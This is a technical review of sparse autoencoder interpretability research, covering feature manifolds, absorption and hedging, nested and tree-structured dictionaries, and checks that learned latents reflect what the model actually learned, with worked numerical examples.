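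*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a two-dimensional feature counts as one feature. It calls a feature *reducible* if some rotation separates it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent, so they count as two features. A dog has only one breed at a time, so breeds can be separate features too. Points around a circle meet neither condition, so they count as a single two-dimensional feature.

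To find such features, researchers grouped latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 sentences like "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar ones about months, while Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. The team moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word. Text about "very late" on a given day also landed further round the circle, towards the next day. GPT-2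 has the circles too but fails at the task, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

A simple calculation shows why a dictionary might keep adding latents to a circle. Suppose the points are spread evenly round it, only one latent may be active, and n latents point outwards at equal angles. The average squared error, as a share of the squared radius, is

1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

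which is 18% for 4 latents, 5% for 8, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, and it never reaches zero. Four latents pointing along two perpendicular axes, one in each direction, would rebuild every point exactly if two could be active at once. But a sparsity penalty makes the second active latent expensive, so many narrow *tiles* can be cheaper than a few axes.

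In practice this means that a dictionary may spend latents on ever-smaller arcs of one common feature instead of learning rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied that trade-off. ("Manifold" is the general word for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.) In their model, the feature of rank i by frequency occurs in proportion to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when it gets n latents. If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

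N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. In one simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold. A dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents tiled that manifold.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. Tiling continued on circles and spheres where every point was equally far from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if features can be weak or strong, the dictionaries stopped after about two latents per dimension, which is enough for a set of axes. Engels and colleagues found that the circles in GPT-2 do vary in this way. Tiling probably stopped because a ReLU latent becomes active when its input passes a fixed threshold. If all points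 are equally far from the centre, only those in a narrow arc pass the threshold, but if the distance varies, a strong activation at a wide angle can pass it too. TopK has no fixed threshold, so it might still allow tiling, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

Their estimate of α doesn't settle the matter either. They measured how quickly latent frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took α to be about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Also, if heavy tiling were common, many latents should have another latent pointing in almost the same direction, but very few did in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries they checked.

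Latents in real dictionaries seem to fall between tiles and axes. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes *shattering*, where each part of a manifold has its own latent, from *compact capture*, where a few shared latents act as axes for the whole manifold. *Dilution* is in between, with more latents that each cover a region and overlap. The full study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, first trained dictionaries on synthetic manifolds and varied only the number of active latents. Shattering occurred when very few were active, compact capture was best at around four, and dilution began above that. The number of active latents can therefore change what a latent represents even when the dictionary's size stays the same.

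Five types of dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B all showed dilution. On the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. On the temperature manifold, an automated tool labelled a latent at one end "Cold weather and its effects" and gave a latent at the opposite end a label about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but someone reading them one at a time would not learn that the model has a temperature scale.

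One remedy is to regroup the latents that a feature has been split into. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but in the Llama study this method failed to recover the known groups for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked much better. It also revealed a scale nobody had been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

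Another remedy is to make each dictionary item a block of several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structuring Sparsity*, penalising the number of active blocks but not the values inside them. This can save bits. Naming one of 16,384 items takes 14 bits. If each value takes 7 bits, two separate latents take 2 × (14 + 7) = 42 bits, while a block of two directions needs only one name and takes 14 + 2 × 7 = 28 bits.

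On synthetic manifolds, the blocks recovered 93–97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK dictionary. On DINOv3, an image model, the blocks also gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. These results suggest that some splitting comes from using single directions to represent concepts that have several dimensions. But someone still has to decide how many directions to put in each block, and larger blocks always reconstruct better.

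### Fixing the grain by the question

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. In their tests, no one size was reliably best. When a classifier used a single latent to detect a property such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the dataset. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether the classifier for that category got worse while those for other categories stayed the same. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not consistently. They removed at most 50 latents at a time, so a concept split across hundreds of latents might have survived.

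How many features a dictionary needs depends on the distinctions the question requires. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats medical text differently from legal text needs only broad latents, and a small dictionary has fewer to search. An auditor looking for knowledge of one dangerous chemical needs a dictionary that separates it from household chemicals. Dictionaries tend to learn common concepts before rare ones, so a small one may have no latent for the dangerous chemical. Leask and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's larger dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. An auditor who finds no latent for the chemical should try a larger dictionary before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

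Bricken and colleagues also suggest using a coarse dictionary to find general categories, then a finer one to investigate the interesting ones. This is how they got from one Base64 latent to the discovery about readable text.

A count of latents means little without the size of the dictionary and the number active per token. One dictionary might have 40 latents about deception, while another for the same model might have 6 or 300. It is more informative to report the same experiment at, say, 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents, with the reconstruction error for each. If removing every latent about deception changes the model's answers by a similar amount at each size, the result probably doesn't depend on dictionary size. If the effect appears at only one size, the researcher should say so and look at which latents split or disappeared at the others.

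## Features with gaps and features that merge concepts

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still represent that concept badly. In *absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents the general concept there instead. In *hedging*, a latent for one concept also contains part of a related concept that has no latent of its own. Making a dictionary larger reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

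Both faults matter most when someone relies on a single latent. An auditor who watches a "deception" latent will miss any kind of deception that another latent has absorbed. If the latent is hedged, turning it up or down will also change something other than deception.

### How absorption saves an active latent

Suppose that 10% of tokens start with S, and that the word "short" makes up 2% of all tokens. "Short" always starts with S, so the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Let the two features have perpendicular directions s and t and always have strength 1. The activation is then s on most S words and s + t on "short". A dictionary with two latents can represent this in two ways:

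| | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| General latent is active on | all S words | all S words except "short" |
| Specific latent adds | t | s + t |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Mean active latents per token | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of S words the general latent misses | 0 | 20% |

Both versions reconstruct perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty and therefore a lower loss. The general latent does not activate on "short" because its encoder direction is s − t, which gives 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

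In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault and proved that moving towards it lowers the training loss. They varied the degree of absorption, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), with the general latent reading along s − δt and the specific latent adding t + δs. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. In this example the latents' values add up to 0.12 − 0.02δ on average, so any increase in δ lowers an L1 penalty.

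The proof compares only the dictionaries along this path, so it doesn't show that training must end in absorption. It also assumes perpendicular features of constant strength, no biases and a strict hierarchy. It lets the specific latent's direction grow longer, although most dictionaries fix that length at 1. Fixing the length doesn't change the result, because the specific latent then needs a value of √2 on "short" and the average total is 0.108, which is still below 0.12.

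Chanin and colleagues relaxed some of the other assumptions in simulations. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent often activated weakly instead of not at all. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.67 on tokens with both features. They call this *partial absorption*.

TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but absorption also helps them stay within their limit on active latents. In one simulation, an average of 2.14 out of 12 features were present in each input, but the dictionary could use an average of only two latents. Absorbing one feature into another reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.9, and the trained dictionary showed this absorption.

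### The first-letter experiment

Researchers need a concept whose cases they can list to find gaps in a real dictionary. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activations on that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector. They compared each probe with the most similar latent in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes.

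One latent seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

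The model relied on that contribution. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent, but after the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from it, removing what remained had no significant effect.

They then measured how common this is:

1. They chose the main latents for each letter, adding another whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", therefore doesn't count as absorption.
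2. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly although all the main latents were silent.
3. They estimated how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters. A word counted as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1 and that latent's direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right. In the invented example above, it would be 20%. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries and varied widely between letters.

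These rates probably underestimate absorption in this task, because the method misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word has one and large dictionaries contain many single-word latents that could absorb it. The experiment doesn't show how often a concept like deception would be absorbed.

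Absorption is also easy to miss with the usual tests of descriptions, because the strongest examples for the S latent all start with S. Finding the gap requires collecting words that *should* activate the latent and checking which ones don't.

### Why a smaller dictionary isn't the answer

If the dictionary has room for only one latent, no "short" latent can absorb anything. But the remaining latent now has a reason to include part of "short". Suppose its direction has length 1, and ignore the baseline vector that SAEs add to every reconstruction. The squared errors are:

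| Latent's direction | Error on other S words | Error on "short" | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.97s + 0.23t | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.015 |

The mixed direction is slightly wrong on every S word, but it reduces the large error on "short" enough to lower the average error by about a quarter. The latent is active on the same 10% of tokens either way, so a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't discourage the mixture.

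In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) called this hedging. They trained a single latent on two features in the same proportions, with the specific feature present in 20% of the cases where the general one was. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, close to the ratio in the table. The mixture appeared in both the encoder and the decoder. But absorption makes the encoder and decoder differ, because the general latent's encoder changes while its decoder still adds the general feature's direction.

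Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the two features were more likely to occur together, the single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty. A strong penalty prevented this, because a mixed latent would also be active when the second feature occurred alone. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent contained a negative amount of the second one, and no penalty removed it. A dictionary with two latents recovered both features in each of these cases, but in a strict hierarchy, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

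Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then training both it and an unextended copy further. If an old latent's direction included a component of a feature that had no latent of its own, the direction should lose that component once the feature gets one. The researchers measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two dictionaries along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along random directions.

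On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. The decline is more convincing than the remaining amount, because random directions may be too low a baseline. New latents point in directions along which the model's activations vary, and old latents probably move mostly in those directions too.

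In an example that is easier to interpret, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheets linked in HTML. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

### Too few or too many active latents

The number of active latents per token affects both faults. In the first-letter experiment, latents in very sparse dictionaries were rarely wrong when active but missed many cases. Dictionaries with more active latents caught more cases but gave more false alarms. The best balance was around 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best setting also differed by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best in the sparsest dictionaries. A single setting for the whole dictionary is therefore a compromise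 between common and rare features.

Too strict a limit can also cause concepts to merge. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyses a dictionary with two latents for three concepts. Suppose the concepts are thunder, lightning and rain, and the dictionary has latents for lightning and rain. The lightning latent could be replaced by a merged one that is active only when thunder and lightning occur together, and that adds both to the reconstruction.

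Suppose lightning occurs with thunder in 3% of texts, with rain but no thunder in 2%, and alone in another 2%. If both latents may be active at once, merging improves the reconstruction in 3% of texts and worsens it in 4%, so separate latents are better. If only one latent may be active, the dictionary can't represent lightning and rain together even with separate latents. Merging then worsens the reconstruction only in the 2% of texts where lightning is alone, so the merged latent is better. Whether merging helps can therefore depend on the limit on active latents, even when the concepts and the dictionary's size stay the same.

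### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first 128 latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first 512 the next, and so on up to the full size. Each has to reconstruct the activations without the latents that come after it. The loss adds up the errors:

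L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. (A further term revives dead latents.) The early latents have to be useful by themselves, so they tend to represent general concepts, while the later ones can add detail.

The S example shows why this works against absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent and the full one contains both:

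| General latent | Error of the first latent alone | Error of both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Absorbed | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Contains a little of "short" | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

If the general latent is absorbed, it contributes nothing on "short", which doubles the first error. But the loss is lowest when the latent is slightly hedged. Chanin and colleagues point out in *Feature Hedging* that hedging is worst in very small dictionaries, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary are very small dictionaries.

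Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on invented features arranged in a tree. It recovered directions close to the true ones, while a standard SAE absorbed general features into specific ones. They also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one activated on female words, including the name "Lily". In a standard dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

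On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption than standard ones but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. They were also better at detecting a named concept with a few latents and at removing one concept without disturbing others. Standard dictionaries often got worse at such tasks as they grew, while Matryoshka dictionaries usually stayed as good or improved. Matryoshka dictionaries took modestly longer to train.

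*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that, even with the nested loss, the same useful features may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

Giving the inner levels less weight can reduce hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two roughly cancel. In a simulation with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, Chanin and colleagues got a nearly perfect dictionary by giving the inner level a weight of 0.25. When the specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the general one did, no single weight suited all three. The best weight left the most common feature slightly hedged and the rarest slightly absorbed.

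The researchers also trained dictionaries with five levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on detecting concepts, on splitting and on one test of removing concepts. On a second removal test, larger inner weights did better. The two tests should measure the same thing, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why the results differed.

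### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka dictionary encourages general latents but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. A latent can be active only if its parent is. If "short" has "starts with S" as its parent, "starts with S" must be active whenever "short" is, so the absorbed version in the first table is impossible. The loss has the same form as a Matryoshka loss, with the latents up to each layer reconstructing the activations together.

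A latent can be active nearly every time another is without being a meaningful parent of it. Cao and colleagues found one latent in their dictionaries that had no clear meaning but was active on about 20% of tokens, so it was active nearly every time many unrelated latents were. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today", but was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it seemed to be the parent of a latent for politics. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to match the child's concept, as estimated by a linear probe.

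The comparison used dictionaries of about 24,600 latents trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries. They did slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composed latents. They also contained many more parent–child pairs that met both conditions, though that measure closely matches what the method was designed to produce. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases.

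The main drawback is dead latents, since a latent can't learn while its parent is inactive. During training, Cao and colleagues periodically moved dead latents to parents that were often active or left large errors. In one test, these moves reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8% to almost none. That test also used a loss meant to revive dead latents in every layer. The main dictionaries used this loss only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation.

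The tree has two other likely weaknesses. Each latent has only one parent, so a latent for poodles can't sit under both "dog" and "pet". The first layer also has to reconstruct the activations alone with 6,144 latents, or 1,536 in the deeper version, so it should be prone to hedging. Cao and colleagues did not measure hedging.

### The price of monosemantic latents

Mencattini and colleagues study what is lost when each latent must stand for one concept. They compare dictionaries on *rate* (the mean number of active latents), *distortion* (the mean squared error) and *polysemanticity*. To measure polysemanticity, they find the true concept closest to each latent's direction, subtract the squared cosine between them from 1, and average over the latents. A latent that points along one concept scores 0. The absorbed "short" latent scores 0.5 because it points along s + t, halfway between two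 perpendicular concepts.

Their most general theorem shows that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This result is weak because it follows from having fewer dictionaries to choose from, and the same would be true of any extra requirement, however arbitrary. A stricter limit can also leave the best rate and distortion unchanged.

A second result gives the size of the cost under stronger assumptions: perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent, no biases, and latents that add whole concepts. If each latent stands for one concept, each active latent removes one unit of squared error, so

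rate + distortion = mean number of concepts present

In the S example, the mean number of concepts per token is 0.12, so a clean dictionary needs 0.12 active latents per token for perfect reconstruction. If it uses only 0.10, it has an error of 0.02. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs perfectly with 0.10. The difference of 0.02 equals the fraction of tokens where the two features occur together, so it would be 0.05 if "short" made up 5% of tokens.

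Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, where the concepts' directions have to overlap. Stricter limits on polysemanticity again led to worse reconstruction or more active latents, so the pattern also appears when concepts aren't perpendicular.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that whether concepts merge depends on how often they occur together, and that correlation is only a rough guide to this. In one of their examples, uncorrelated concepts still merge. In *Feature Hedging*, by contrast, a latent trained on two independent features learned one of them cleanly. The difference may come from the baseline vector, which Mencattini and colleagues set to zero. In the hedging experiment, the baseline had learned the average contribution of the missing feature, so there was less benefit to including that feature in the latent.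 Most SAEs have a baseline, so correlation may be the better guide in practice.

They also conclude that making latents more monosemantic without a higher rate or distortion requires different training data, not just a new architecture or training method. But the theorem is about the best possible dictionary. A trained dictionary can fall short of that, so a better method could still improve monosemanticity, rate and distortion together. Tree SAEs, which had less absorption than TopK dictionaries and also reconstructed better, therefore don't necessarily contradict the theorem. The result is still a good reason not to choose dictionaries by sparsity and reconstruction alone, because a dictionary with absorption can score better on both.

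### Testing the measures of polysemanticity

Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so researchers rely on indirect measures of how monosemantic a dictionary is. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these measures using published results from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. They compared pairs of dictionaries in which one had fewer active latents, lower error, or both, and was worse on neither. Under their theory, this more efficient dictionary should be the more polysemantic one. For five of the nine measures, the table gives the share of pairs in which the measure indicated that it was the more monosemantic one instead. Random guessing would give 50%.

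| Measure | TopK dictionaries | ReLU dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Automated descriptions | 89% | 99% |
| Removing knowledge from the model | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 35% | 71% |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common measure clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated descriptions, the most resource-intensive measure, do worst. Description scores can also easily miss the gaps that absorption leaves, which is a separate reason to distrust them. But Mencattini and colleagues' test is weaker evidence against these scores than it appears from the numbers.

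The theorem compares the *best* dictionaries under each limit, while the test compares ordinary trained ones. A badly trained dictionary can have more active latents, a larger error and more mixed latents than a good one. Even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would fail the test on that pair. If better training improves all three quantities together, a result like 89% could mean that the descriptions are working. Invented data with known concepts would allow a fairer test, since researchers could compare each measure directly with the true amount of mixing.

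## Checking that the features belong to the model

Even an accurate description of a latent doesn't show that the model learned or uses the property described. The latent could be an accident of one training run, or it could come from patterns in the text that would appear in almost any network's activations. Five checks help to rule out such explanations:

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
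| Retrain the dictionary with another random seed | The latent is an accident of one run |
| Train a dictionary on an untrained model | The text and architecture alone explain the score |
| Keep the dictionary's directions close to random | Almost any large dictionary would score as well |
| Put the reconstruction back into the model | The dictionary omits much of what the model uses |
| Compare the dictionary with simpler methods | A cheaper tool does the same job |

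### Retraining with another random seed

A number called the seed determines a dictionary's random starting weights. If dictionaries find a model's own features, two that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

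Paulo and Belrose matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with a different one in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

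Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses some readable latents that another run finds.

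The share also depends on the settings. It fell as dictionaries grew or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty than for TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries.

A low share is good evidence that one dictionary isn't a complete list of the model's features. It is weaker evidence that the unshared latents are meaningless, because two dictionaries can cover the same part of the activations with different directions. Suppose one has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, so no latent passes the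 0.7 threshold.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this effect with 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They took a latent from one dictionary and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

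Removing a random set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

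The unstable latents were more consistent across runs as a group than individually. Their directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions from one run also captured much of the unstable group in another. But by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the group filled about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance. Their simulation makes the explanation more plausible. They placed 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

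They also used repeated runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several dictionaries, kept those most likely to reappear and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

Stability alone doesn't show that features belong to the model, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable. In the GPT-2 comparison, ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed 83% of the variance with 62 latents active, while TopK dictionaries reconstructed 89% with 64. A latent could also reappear in every run because of a regularity in the text.

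### Training on an untrained model

A dictionary for a model with random weights can't contain anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained models with four variants:

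- the model's actual weights before training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix
- the same random weights, but with the trained table of token vectors left in place
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each dictionary, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

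In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

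The latents themselves differed. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "papers" and another to "trainers", while a latent from the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and didn't grow, so the latents mostly kept detecting single tokens. Single-token latents are easy to describe, which is why they score well.

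Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure in random networks. It may come from the input. If the token vectors x are sparse sums of some directions, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. A dictionary trained on the output could therefore find the same structure as one trained on the input.

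Random layers may also create or strengthen such structure. In small experiments, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to reconstruct from few latents. When the researchers passed in random noise instead, the outputs were nearly as sparse as those from structured inputs. They found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in a transformer.

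Given this result, a high average description score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The result doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models contain only token detectors, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, although the descriptions could still score well. In a 2024 study of chess-playing transformers, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues tested latents against a list of known facts about the board. Latents from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model.

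The chess study also shows how a pattern in the input can inflate a score. In the first layer, where classifiers detected little information about the board, the dictionary still scored 0.52. Many pieces stay on their starting squares, so a latent can predict where they are without representing the position. When the researchers excluded those pieces, the score fell to 0.01.

### Keeping the directions close to random

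A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents might also score well just because there are so many to choose from. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting what a dictionary could learn. They did this partly because the decoder directions moved so little in ordinary training. After 5% of one run, a dictionary already reconstructed 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values.

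They trained three restricted kinds of dictionary. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random, and another did the same with its encoder directions. The third could move its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their starting point. For BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Dictionary | Variance reconstructed | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
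|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder.

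Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones is a little too strong. On the detection test, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained dictionary scored 0.72 and the restricted one 0.66, a gap of over a quarter of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. Across two models and several layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

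A similarity of 0.8 also lets a direction change a lot during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can gain a component of 0.6 along a new, perpendicular direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular feature, so reaching 0.6 would be a big improvement. Training could also adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. But under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a new component of only about 0.31, the scores fell only modestly, from 0.66 to 0.64 for detection and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing.

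The dictionaries with fully fixed parts are therefore cleaner baselines, and they did worse on most of the tests. In the dictionary with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7. But the gap on concept detection was small, which suggests that much of the score comes from picking the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will correlate with almost any concept.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well without having found the right directions.

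Their claim that real models would be harder still is less certain. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference typically adds an error of about √20/10, or 0.45, to the reading of a feature of strength 1. With 160 active in 2,304 dimensions, the error is about 0.26. The simulation was therefore unusually crowded, although TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

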